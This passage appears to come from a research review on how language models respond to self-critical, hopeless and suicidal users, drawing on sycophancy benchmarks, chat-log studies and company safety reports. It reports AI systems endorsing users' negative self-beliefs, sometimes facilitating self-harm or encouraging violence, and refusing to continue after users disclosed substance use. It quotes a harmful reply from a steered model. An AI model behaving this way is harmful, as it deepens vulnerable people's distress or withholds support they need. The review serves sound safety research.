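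Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary version of a model, which had no special instructions, with accuracy-first, mildly agreeable and strongly agreeable versions. In a study of 200 people who discussed policy questions, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the strongly agreeable version averaged 4.47. People were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with any of the others. But neither agreeable version got significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three standard tests, so there may have been little more approval to gain.

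Naveed and Fain also measured something close to confirming a low opinion. They asked each version for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user about the work. When the user said "I really dislike" it, the ordinary version's feedback became more negative in 98% of comparisons, leaving out ties. Even the accuracy-first version's feedback became more negative in 93%. When the user said "I wrote" it, the ordinary version's feedback became more positive in about 80%.

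An assistant will therefore lower its opinion of a poem to match the user's. It isn't clear how it would respond to a user who wrote the poem and hates it, because the test never had a user say both, and the two remarks had opposite effects separately. Judging a poem harshly is also much less serious than judging its author harshly.

People also dislike some kinds of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people across three studies rated a chatbot after reading its conversations with someone else, much as paid raters do. Two of the studies asked whether readers would want to use the chatbot. Those who saw more flattery and eagerness to please were less keen to use it (correlations of −.18 and −.23), while those who saw more enthusiasm were keener (.29 and .32). Seeing more uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to wanting to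 use the chatbot (.01 and .07), although readers who saw more of it also thought the chatbot more empathetic (.34 in both studies).

If paid raters react the same way, they will mark down flattery but not agreement. An assistant that sympathetically accepts a user's negative view of himself would then lose few points.

Users' accounts are more mixed. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analyzed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. By a rough count based on word lists, about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behavior and about 9% expressed serious concern. Many users found flattery irritating, and some stopped trusting the chatbot. Those who valued validation tended to have low self-esteem, a history of trauma or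 little support from others. Some said it had helped them with self-criticism.

The validating replies described in these posts were consoling. In one, the chatbot tells a struggling person that getting this far is already remarkable. The posts suggest that people with low self-esteem want comfort from an assistant more than criticism. One user with anxiety said that ChatGPT supplied statistics about illness whenever asked, but resented this because it left them stuck in a cycle of worry.

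Reddit posts are a poor place to look for cases of assistants confirming negative self-views, though. A user whose assistant agrees that he is a failure may think it is being honest, and would then have no reason to join a discussion about sycophancy.

None of these studies tested the central prediction directly. The participants talked about quarrels, public policy and emails, or read other people's conversations, and the users in the training experiment were simulated. Researchers could test it by first measuring people's self-views and how certain they are of them. They could then offer each person a choice of replies to a self-critical message, which would reassure the person, acknowledge the feeling or endorse the belief. They would need to record which reply people choose, which they give a thumbs-up, and which assistant they return to a week later, since the human studies suggest these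 could differ.

### Memory and personalization

Many assistants can now store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. In the illustration, criticism scores higher only when the model has strong evidence of a negative self-view, which a single message rarely provides. A stored note that the user often calls himself a failure would provide that evidence whenever the model used it. A request for help with a cover letter might then get a reply suited to someone who expects to be rejected.

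Evidence that memory makes assistants more sycophantic is thin. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but said it had no evidence of a broad increase. Du and colleagues predict that personalized sycophancy will do more harm than the generic kind because the user feels that the assistant knows him. Their examples involve praise, such as an assistant that endorses a reckless investment and mentions the user's expertise in finance. The same reasoning applies when an assistant agrees with a user's self-criticism. The user can dismiss "You're probably right" more easily than a reply that lists the three jobs he has lost since the spring.

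An assistant with memory could also influence a user's self-view as a spouse can. If it remembers the user's low opinion of himself and treats it as a settled fact, it might help keep that opinion in place, as partners who shared a person's self-view did in Swann and Predmore's experiment. But it could also remember evidence against that opinion, such as a colleague's thanks or an exam that went well.

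Users can also ask for criticism. About 8% of the discussion that Noshin and colleagues analyzed concerned users' instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, for example by telling it to challenge their reasoning. Such instructions are sensible for someone who suspects the chatbot of flattering him, but "be brutally honest with me" may be negative feedback seeking when it comes from someone who already thinks badly of himself. An assistant that obeys could then confirm his self-view while appearing to avoid sycophancy.

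### Would raters prefer consolation?

Most people who read "I am worthless" want to comfort the person who wrote it, so paid raters will probably prefer consoling replies. A reward model trained on their choices should then give a low score to any reply that plainly agrees. Users with negative self-views also enjoy praise when they first hear it, which is when they are most likely to click thumbs-up. If training relies mainly on paid ratings and clicks, an assistant is more likely to reassure too much than to confirm a low self-view.

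This objection works well against harsh replies but less well against sympathetic ones, because a reply can console someone and still endorse his belief. Suppose a rater compares "You've let people down, and carrying that must be exhausting" with "What happened that made you think so?" The first sounds warmer but confirms that he let people down. The second leaves the question open but could seem cold, and participants in Naveed and Fain's study found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful than the others. Marigold and colleagues also found that people with low self-esteem tend to prefer sympathy to attempts to cheer them up. Both raters and users might therefore reward the first reply for its kindness, and the assistant would also learn to agree with the negative belief.

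Reassurance can also go wrong when a company judges its assistant by return visits. In Joiner's loop the girlfriend eventually tires of the questions, but an assistant will answer them every night. Each new request would raise the return rate, so the company could mistake someone's inability to believe the answer for satisfaction with it.

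## How language models answer users who run themselves down

Language models sympathize much more often than humans do with people who ask for personal advice. They would probably also sympathize with someone who writes "I failed again, I'm useless," but it is less clear whether they would agree that he is useless. Most tests of sycophancy use messages from people who think too well of themselves or their ideas, and models may respond differently to people who think too little of themselves.

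*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates two behaviors that other tests often combine. A model shows sycophantic agreement if it accepts a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5, and sycophantic praise if it tells him he is brilliant. A model that praises a user who thinks he is a genius is also agreeing with him, but if he thinks he is stupid, praising him means disagreeing with him.

### Sympathy and agreement in ELEPHANT

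Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT in *Social Sycophancy*. The benchmark measures how far models protect a user's "face", the self-image the person wants others to accept. They gave 3,027 requests for personal advice, nearly all from Reddit, to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They compared the replies with human answers to the same requests, using GPT-4o as the judge.

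Two of ELEPHANT's measures matter most here. A reply counts as validation if it shows understanding of the user's feelings or respects their perspective or self-view, and as accepting the framing if it goes along with the assumptions in the request instead of challenging them. The models validated the user in 76% of replies and accepted the framing in 90%, compared with 22% and 60% for people.

Some of the requests come from people who are unhappy with themselves. One person who mentioned depression and social anxiety asked how to be more positive and friendly. GPT-4o replied that it was great that they recognized their progress and suggested some strategies, while a person recommended daily lists of things to be grateful for. But the main scores combine such requests with questions about partners, unpaid loans and unanswered texts, so they don't specifically show how models respond to negative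 self-views.

ELEPHANT's definitions would also make a separate score hard to interpret. The table applies them to four replies to "I failed again, I'm useless," though the judge might decide some cases differently.

| Reply | Validation? | Accepts the framing? |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing the belief: "You've let people down, and that must be exhausting." | Yes | Yes |
| Acknowledging the feeling: "No wonder you feel low after that result." | Yes | Probably |
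| Reassurance: "I'm so sorry. You're not useless at all." | Yes | No |
| Examining the evidence: "What happened? Does anything not fit?" | No | No |

A reply that endorses a user's negative belief about themselves could get the same sycophancy scores as one that only acknowledges the feeling. Reassurance looks less sycophantic than either, although it is the only one of the three that flatters the user.

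Later researchers have found similar problems. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark of sycophancy over several turns, reports that ELEPHANT's validation judge flags any acknowledgment of feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. The framing judge also flagged many correct replies when the researchers varied the style of the replies. Replies written to score as low as possible on ELEPHANT mostly failed the separate *FIGS* standard for appropriate validation. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that judges of this kind sometimes counted sympathy for someone else in the story as sympathy for the user.

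The human baseline of 22% is also a poor guide to how often a friend would sympathize. About 61% of the requests came from r/LifeProTips, a forum for practical tips, where people probably console each other less than friends do. The figure does seem stable, because in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) rescored the human answers and got 19.3% for validation and 63.3% for framing.

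Yang and colleagues also ran ELEPHANT on three small open models at each stage of their training. The models' average scores across its measures ranged from 75% to 84% after they learned from example replies, and from 74% to 87% at the end of training, which included a stage based on preferences between replies. At least in these models, training on preferences may therefore matter less than the choice of examples.

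### Blaming people who did nothing wrong

Another part of ELEPHANT is more relevant to undeserved self-blame. It uses 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had blamed half the posters and cleared the other half. The researchers asked each model for a one-word verdict.

| | Cleared posters whom Reddit blamed | Blamed posters whom Reddit cleared |
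|---|---|---|
| Average of eight models | 44% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |

Cheng, Yu and colleagues concentrated on the first column, which covers people who behaved badly, because clearing them is the familiar kind of sycophancy. The second column, which covers people Reddit had cleared, matters more for a user who blames himself too readily. GPT-4o rarely blamed these people, but Gemini blamed almost half of them. The models that flattered least did not necessarily judge people fairly.

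Many posters presumably hoped the forum would clear them, so the second column doesn't show how models answer people who are already convinced of their guilt. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. The later conference version, *ELEPHANT*, reports that 11 models protected users' face 45 percentage points more often than people did. Face here means the self-image a person *wants*. If a man who calls himself useless would like to think better of himself, agreeing with him threatens his face, so a high score could even mean that a model contradicts him.

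### Prompts that ask for praise

Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited eight versions of Google's Gemini with 350 prompts in seven categories. Two categories concern the users themselves. In one, users demand praise for their intellect or abilities, and in the other they want their lifestyle choices affirmed. The others cover things like false premises, claims of authority and unethical plans. None of the seven definitions mentions users with a low opinion of themselves.

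A Gemini model scored each reply from 1 (neutral or appropriately resistant) to 5 (enthusiastically sycophantic). Demands for praise got the most sycophantic replies, averaging 3.27, compared with 1.72 for unethical plans. A short instruction to put truth above agreement and challenge false premises reduced the average for demands for praise to 1.28.

That instruction might also make Gemini dispute "I'm useless," but the audit can't show this. If it did, Gemini would probably contradict the user bluntly, and people with low self-esteem tend not to believe blunt contradiction. The scores also need independent confirmation, because the main judge was a Gemini model that was one of the eight under test, and the five human raters who checked it were Keough, three family members and one other person he knew.

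SycoDrift, a test set from Meta, includes negative self-views. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages in five subject areas, including users' beliefs about themselves. A model fails if it validates a belief that is inflated, diminished or disconnected from reality. The main results combine the five areas, so they don't show how often models validated diminished self-views.

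The scoring might miss some of these cases anyway. The judge labels personal claims that nobody can check as grounded unless something suggests they are distorted. The examples of distorted claims are grandiose or paranoid, such as the belief that large groups are plotting against the user. "I've always been a failure" is neither, so the judge might treat it as an ordinary report of someone's experience, in which case agreeing with it would not count as a mistake.

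The combined results still suggest which self-critical users are most at risk of having a model agree with them. When the 14 models had no background information about the user, they wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who invited it. Users counted as closed if they were upset, defensive or treated the matter as settled. A person who is certain that he is worthless would usually fit this description, so he may be the most likely to get the confirmation that, on Swann's account, he also wants most.

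Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a short profile of the user directly before the message raised wrong agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase appeared in all 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Earlier evidence that memory makes assistants more sycophantic was thin. This evidence is considerably better, although the users were invented and their profiles were clearer than the scattered notes a real assistant keeps.

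Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a more reassuring result in existing records of which replies people preferred. In one of three datasets, when users made unsupported claims about themselves, people preferred the less validating reply more often, by 7.7 percentage points. The other two datasets had too few such claims to analyze.

### Questions from an eating disorder forum

In the test that best separates sympathy from agreement, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026, *Safer for Whom?*) gave 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders to three models that anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 27B). People with eating disorders often experience the illness as part of who they are, so some may hold their low opinion of their bodies firmly enough for Swann's theory to apply.

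Claude rated the risk in each reply as low, medium or high in seven categories. The rubric for one category, reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons, distinguishes agreeing with a negative belief, giving generic reassurance, and acknowledging the emotion without endorsing the belief. Most other benchmarks would count the last two, and perhaps all three, as the same.

The models' scores for negative self-beliefs fell between their best scores, for not helping users hide their symptoms, and their worst, for avoiding unsuitable health advice and encouragement of disordered behavior. The scores are average risk ratings, so they don't show how often replies agreed with a negative belief. A clinician who rated replies to 30 of the questions agreed with Claude more closely on negative self-beliefs than on any other category, which suggests that an automated judge can apply the distinction.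 Across all seven categories, though, Claude rated the risk lower than the clinician did in 18% of cases and higher in 7%.

Models gave safer replies when users said they were ill. Adding a profile that mentioned an eating disorder raised the overall safety score by 10 to 14 points out of 100, and the score for negative self-beliefs rose too. Without a profile, the models gave about twice as many high-risk replies, although the questions often contained forum slang that should have been a warning. If models treat low mood in the same way, a user who says he has depression will get a more careful reply than one who only says he ruins everything.

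Profiles with a low body mass index also got safer replies than matching profiles with a high one, by about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and 25 for Qwen, though heavier users may be just as ashamed of their bodies. Wang and colleagues compared the models only with each other, so forum members might have answered better or worse.

### Over-validation and blame

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compared language models with human peer counselors in sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy. The models validated users too much, sometimes agreeing with harmful behavior, but they also refused to continue when users disclosed certain problems, such as substance use or a specific disorder. A model could therefore sympathize with a user who runs himself down until he mentions a diagnosis, then send him elsewhere.

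In 2025, Iftikhar and colleagues audited "LLM counselors" against professional standards. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), they found systematic violations in areas such as risk management, confidentiality and referral. Those standards cover safety and privacy more than how to respond to self-criticism.

Blaming the user is rarer in this literature. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for mental health conversations, includes a sample dialogue in which a client keeps losing jobs and doesn't know what is wrong with her. The counselor suggests she ask herself whether she is really making the effort that employers expect. The example shows how a reply can endorse a low self-view without insulting the client, but not how often models do this.

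*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) steered a model's internal activity to make it behave badly. In one example, a user is angry at themselves for not handling a situation better. The unsteered model warned that self-blame can be damaging, told the user they were capable and strong, and asked, as a cognitive therapist might, whether they would be as harsh with a friend. The steered model first said that the anger was okay, and then that the user was "supposed to be weak, and vulnerable, and broken."

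The steered reply moves from acknowledging a feeling to endorsing a belief within a few sentences, in the same gentle tone. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing models for users' well-being, describes the same shift in conversations with delusional users, where a user took ordinary supportive language as part of the evidence that the assistant agreed. The steered example shows that a model can write such a reply, but not how often an unsteered model would.

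### Going over the same problem

Nina and Leah's conversation got bleaker because each reply added to the last. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues could observe this with a chatbot, because they scored only one reply to each message.

In SycoDrift, some models received a long, pre-written conversation before the final message. Wrong agreement fell by 1.5 percentage points when that conversation was about mathematics, science and coding. It rose by between 1.7 and 2.6 points when the conversation was about someone's personal life, even if that person was not the user. Personal talk, rather than length alone, seems to make models slightly more agreeable. But the models had no part in writing those conversations, so the effect could be larger when a chatbot's own replies influence what the user says next.

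The psychiatrist Marc Augustin, a co-author of a review of AI-related delusions, thinks three chatbot behaviors reinforce each other: agreeing with users, copying their way of speaking and personalizing replies from earlier conversations. According to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*, he cites research in which chatbots rephrased what people said and extrapolated from it. Leah did the same when she turned one missed party into "people like us always get left out." But the chatbots in that research were telling people that they were unique and their ideas important, and chatbots may not extrapolate from gloomy ideas in the same way.

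*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) gives a contrasting example from a long conversation. A scripted user loses a project to a hostile colleague, gets a harsh email from a manager in front of the whole team, and then learns that everyone else went to tea without them. GPT-4o acknowledged the user's frustration over the project and helped them look for parts of the next one to claim as their own. After the email, it suggested writing things down so that the colleague's misconduct would not define them. The paper credits these replies with helping to rebuild the user's self-worth. Since the setbacks were scripted, the example is better evidence of how GPT-4o replies than of how its replies affect anyone's self-worth.

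Researchers could test whether chatbots encourage rumination by following real users for several weeks, as others have followed pairs of friends. They could count how often the assistant encourages a user to keep discussing the same problem or adds a gloomier interpretation, and check whether the user's opinion of himself falls afterward.

### What the companies report

AI companies have access to far more of these conversations than any outside researcher, but they choose what to measure and publish. The Hindustan Times article, which first appeared in The Wall Street Journal, summarizes several of the companies' self-reported claims.

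Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and found sycophancy most often when people asked for relationship advice. Claude commonly agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The company said that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in these conversations, and that Opus 4.8 had improved further.

These figures concern users who blame someone else. The same habit could harm a user who blames himself, because a model that accepts his account of a quarrel will also accept it when he says he was at fault. Myra Cheng, who led the ELEPHANT work, told the newspaper that a model "has no idea which parts of a prompt are wrong." The model has only his account, whereas a friend who knows both people might recognize that he always takes the blame.

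OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5. These figures don't distinguish flattery from agreement with users' self-criticism, so they can't show whether both fell.

Google's statement comes closest to the distinction that matters for negative self-views. The company said in April 2026 that it had trained Gemini to avoid confirming false beliefs and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact." If a user says "I'm useless," this would mean acknowledging that he feels useless without agreeing that he is. Training may not fully produce the intended behavior, and Keough's audit can't be used to check whether it did, because he collected the replies before January 2, 2026, and his prompts didn't voice low self-views.

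### How users feel afterward

Benchmarks like ELEPHANT and SycoDrift score what models write but don't measure how users feel after reading it. Some indirect evidence comes from an April 2026 survey in which the American Psychological Association asked more than 1,200 psychologists about patients who use chatbots.

| What psychologists reported | Share of psychologists |
|---|---|
| Patients felt validated by chatbots | 68% |
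| Patients had become dependent on a chatbot | 36% |
| Patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions | 15% |

Many also said that patients had used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping.

These are shares of psychologists, not patients, and the difference is large. If each psychologist has 20 patients, notices every case, and answers yes after seeing at least one, then about 15% of psychologists (1 − 0.992²⁰) would answer yes when only 0.8% of patients had developed distorted thinking. On the same assumptions, the 36% would correspond to about 2% of patients and the 68% to about 5.5%. The real rates could be higher if psychologists miss cases, and the risk to chatbot users would be higher if most patients don't use chatbots. "Distorted thinking" also covers many things besides a low opinion of oneself, and a psychologist can't easily tell whether a chatbot caused it.

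Flattery can also lower people's opinion of themselves later. Some of the Reddit users that Noshin and colleagues studied lost motivation and began to doubt their work when they realized that their confidence rested on ChatGPT's praise. People who already thought badly of themselves could take this discovery as proof that they were right, and might then trust sincere praise even less.

The survey's most common answer, that patients felt validated, is the hardest to interpret. Patients who feel validated by a chatbot may feel better, or they may, like Zech and Rimé's participants, value conversations that leave them as upset as before. Asking patients about their mood and self-esteem before they start using a chatbot and again some weeks later would help distinguish these possibilities, especially if researchers randomly assigned the kind of reply each patient got.

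## How language models answer hopeless and suicidal users

A user who calls himself useless may also write that nothing will ever get better, or that he wants to die. An assistant can sympathize with him, try to keep him safe, or question whether his situation is hopeless. Researchers and companies have mostly tested whether assistants try to keep such users safe, and have paid much less attention to whether assistants agree with the hopelessness.

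### Chatbots compared with clinicians

Jared Moore of Stanford University and his colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o in realistic therapy settings and compared their replies with good clinical practice. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), they reported that the models expressed stigma toward people with mental health conditions and sometimes responded badly to serious symptoms. The models also encouraged clients' delusions, probably because of sycophancy. Larger and newer models had the same problems. The researchers concluded that language models should not replace therapists, partly because a therapeutic relationship needs someone with an identity and something at stake.

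Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, led two studies on suicide. In the first, McBain and colleagues (2025) gave three models the Suicidal Ideation Response Inventory, which tests how well people can judge whether replies to a suicidal person are appropriate. All three models rated the replies too favorably, but two still did as well as mental health professionals or better, while Gemini scored about the same as untrained school staff. Models may also rate replies too favorably when they grade other models, as they do in most of the later tests.

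In the second study, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini questions about suicide at five levels of risk and recorded whether the chatbots answered directly. None directly answered any question at the highest level, according to HealthDay. The chatbots didn't distinguish meaningfully between the lower levels, and their odds of directly answering a high-risk question did not differ reliably from their odds for a very low-risk one. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) also described the chatbots as less consistent at intermediate risk.

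Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were about a tenth of ChatGPT's. If ChatGPT answered half of a set of questions directly, Claude would answer about two-thirds of them and Gemini about 8%. Answering directly more often is not always better or worse, because a direct answer could be dangerous for one question and what a worried parent needs for another. When ChatGPT referred people to a hotline, it consistently gave an outdated number instead of 988, the current Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States, according to PsyPost.

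These studies describe the chatbots people used in 2025. GPT-5 has since replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models. The questions in McBain's second study also differ from what hopeless users often write, which may be a statement about their lives instead of a question.

### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on real conversations. It analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Of the messages whose model could be identified, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o and about 12% from chats with GPT-5.

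There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a Gemini model label them all. Two researchers then read the 81 messages that Gemini had labeled as expressing suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, and agreed with the label on 69. For each of those 69, the researchers checked whether the chatbot did certain things at least once in the next three messages, which would usually include two of its replies.

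| What the chatbot did | Published share | Approximate number out of 69 | Labels that human reviewers upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's pain | 66.2% | 47 | 5 of 10 |
| Discouraged self-harm or pointed to help | 56.4% | 40 | 7 of 10 |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% | 7 | 3 of 10 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a chatbot could do several of these things. The published figures are estimates, which the researchers' formula shifts slightly toward the overall rate in the logs. Reversing the formula gives the approximate numbers in the third column.

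The last column is a reason to treat all three shares with caution. To check Gemini's labels, people reviewed ten messages per label, and they agreed with only three of the ten labeled as encouraging or facilitating self-harm. One disputed message was about resurrecting people, and it wasn't clear whether the chatbot meant the user. If the same rate held here, only about two of the seven cases would be real. But the rate may be higher here, because the ten messages came from anywhere in the logs, and a reply directly after a suicidal message is more likely to be about suicide. With only ten messages reviewed, the true share of correct labels could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

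The 69 messages also came mostly from a few people. Only three of the 19 participants wrote five or more, so the figures depend heavily on how chatbots talked with those three. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The paper's conclusion that even a small error rate can have irreversible consequences does not depend on the exact percentage.

The chatbots did worse when users wrote about hurting other people. After 82 such messages, they acknowledged the user's anger in 59.6% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7% and encouraged it in 33.3%. In one place the paper instead gives 17% for encouraging violence, probably by confusing it with the figure for discouraging it. Only two people wrote five or more of these messages, and the labels for violent replies were no more accurate than the label for encouraging self-harm.

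#### What such a sample can show

The researchers recruited participants through a survey about harm from chatbots, through journalists and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. People whom a chatbot had helped had little reason to take part. The 19 logs therefore provide real examples of these replies, but they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots reply this way to suicidal users in general.

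The researchers also cannot tell from the logs whether the chatbots caused the harm. People may talk to a chatbot more as they become more unwell, and the researchers had no similar logs from users who came to no harm. They mostly lacked diagnoses and other information about participants' mental health.

The participants also differ from the people whom self-verification theory describes. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, and many of the remaining users believed that they had special powers or had made great discoveries. Their chatbots attributed grand significance to them or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, so these users mostly heard that they were extraordinary rather than worthless. The study would have excluded someone with depression who thinks badly of himself and sees no future but has no delusions.

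The definition of a suicidal message is also narrow, covering only explicit statements of intent, desire or plans, so a user who writes that he is tired of everything and sees no point in going on might not count. The researchers acknowledge that people use many euphemisms for suicide, some of which an automated judge will miss.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed a larger collection of 185 first-hand and second-hand reports, 102 of which showed signs of delusions. Having more reports makes it easier to see what the cases have in common, but people chose to send them in, so they may not be representative.

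In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of families and users, alleging harms that include dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The chat-log study doesn't test these claims, and even a complete log can't show what someone would have done without the chatbot.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

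OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages show explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Çelebi (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* that, with more than 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is more than a million people a week.

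OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change such estimates a lot. If its system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who had no suicidal thoughts, those mistakes alone would come to about 0.1% of all users, or two-thirds of the reported figure. The system will also miss some people who are suicidal, so the true number could be higher or lower.

The company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians, and reported several improvements in its replies about suicide and self-harm:

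- In everyday use, the rate of replies that fell short of its standards dropped by an estimated 65% from the August version of GPT-5.
- On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, an automated judge found that 91% of the new model's replies met the standards, compared with 77% for the earlier GPT-5.
- Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.

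OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so the 9% failure rate doesn't mean ChatGPT fails one suicidal user in 11. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether replies across all the mental health categories were desirable, so experts would dispute some of the failures. OpenAI also wrote the standards and published the results itself. Its post includes sample replies to a user with delusions and to one who prefers the chatbot to people, but none to a suicidal user.

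Long conversations have been a particular problem. In August 2025, OpenAI described cases in which ChatGPT gave answers that violated its safeguards, and said it was strengthening those safeguards to keep them reliable over many messages. By October, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations.

In December 2025, Anthropic reported how often several versions of Claude responded appropriately to messages about suicide and self-harm, testing short and long conversations separately.

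| Test | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message that clearly indicates risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A conversation over several messages | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation that an older Claude had begun | 36% | 73% | 91% |

The older model, Opus 4.1, did almost as well as the newer ones in the first row, and its weaknesses became obvious only in conversations of several messages. In the last test, the model reads another Claude model's earlier replies as if it had written them, so it has to change direction partway through the conversation. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives in its app. The app also shows a banner with helplines, such as 988 in the United States and Canada or the Samaritans in the United Kingdom, when a separate model detects signs of suicidal thoughts.

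Anthropic thinks that the improvement over several messages came partly from newer models being better at acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them. This explanation is the closest a company comes to distinguishing sympathy from agreement in conversations about suicide, but Anthropic did not publish a separate score for that ability.

A second test with real conversations gave much worse results. Anthropic asked its models to continue older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, and counted how often they corrected course. The rate was 10% for Opus 4.5, 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5, and 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had not picked out conversations with bad replies, so some may not have needed correcting. It attributed the differences to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and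 had reduced that tendency in Opus.

Opus 4.5 therefore recovered well in conversations about suicide or serious distress, but rarely in others. A user who sees no future but never mentions self-harm could get warm, agreeable replies instead of careful ones. This is only a possibility, because the two tests used different conversations, but it would fit the eating disorder tests, in which models replied more safely to users who said they were ill.

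### Replaying real conversations to newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the same chat logs to test models from 2026. They took stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 of the users and had each model reply to every user message. They kept these replies out of the conversation, so every model saw the same messages. GPT-5.1 judged whether each reply discouraged or facilitated self-harm.

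| Model | Replies that discouraged self-harm | Replies that facilitated self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| Original replies in the logs | 28.0% | 7.0% |

For the first column, the researchers chose 40 stretches of conversation in which the original chatbot had discouraged self-harm at least once, and for the second, 21 different stretches in which it had facilitated self-harm. The first column's percentages are based on every reply in a stretch, including replies to messages that don't mention suicide, so a good model may score far below 100%. They are more useful for comparing models than for judging any one model.

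Most of the newer models no longer facilitated self-harm, even in conversations where the original chatbot had. They differed much more in how often they discouraged it. Claude Haiku 4.5 discouraged self-harm in 52.3% of replies, more than the larger and more recent Opus 4.7, while Sonnet 4.6 did so in 28.3%. The 40 stretches of conversation came from six people, so these rankings could change with a few more users.

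OpenAI made both the judge and the top-scoring model, and both OpenAI and Google helped fund the research. GPT-5.1 and a Gemini model had agreed with human reviewers about equally well in earlier checks, so the choice of judge is less likely to have decided the ranking. Label errors are a bigger concern, because people in the original study rejected most of the "facilitating self-harm" labels that the Gemini judge assigned.

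When GPT-5.4 also received the 350 messages that came before a stretch of conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A model might be copying the bad replies in a longer record, so the researchers adjusted for how the original chatbot had behaved earlier in the conversation. Each additional 100 messages still reduced the rate of discouraging harm, to oneself or others, by about 4 percentage points.

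This result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure of more than 95% for long conversations, because the two tests measure different things. OpenAI's test used conversations in which people asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide, and a model can pass by refusing and replying safely. In *DelusionEval*, a model scores only when it actively discourages self-harm. A model that is very good at refusing dangerous requests could still become less likely, over hundreds of messages, to argue against self-harm.

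Real chatbots may behave differently from these replays because the apps add standing instructions, crisis banners and stored memories, which were not part of the test. Some of these would make replies safer, but memory could make a model more agreeable, as it did for the invented users in SycoDrift.

The American nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, tested the Claude app using accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17. Claude showed crisis resources when testers mentioned self-harm or a crisis, and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. Common Sense Media still recommended that teenagers not use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support, because it concluded that an assistant can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to help. Anthropic requires users to be at least 18, so the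 app isn't meant for the age group tested. But the distinction between handling an open crisis and supporting someone over time applies to adults too.

### Sympathy that leaves the hopelessness alone

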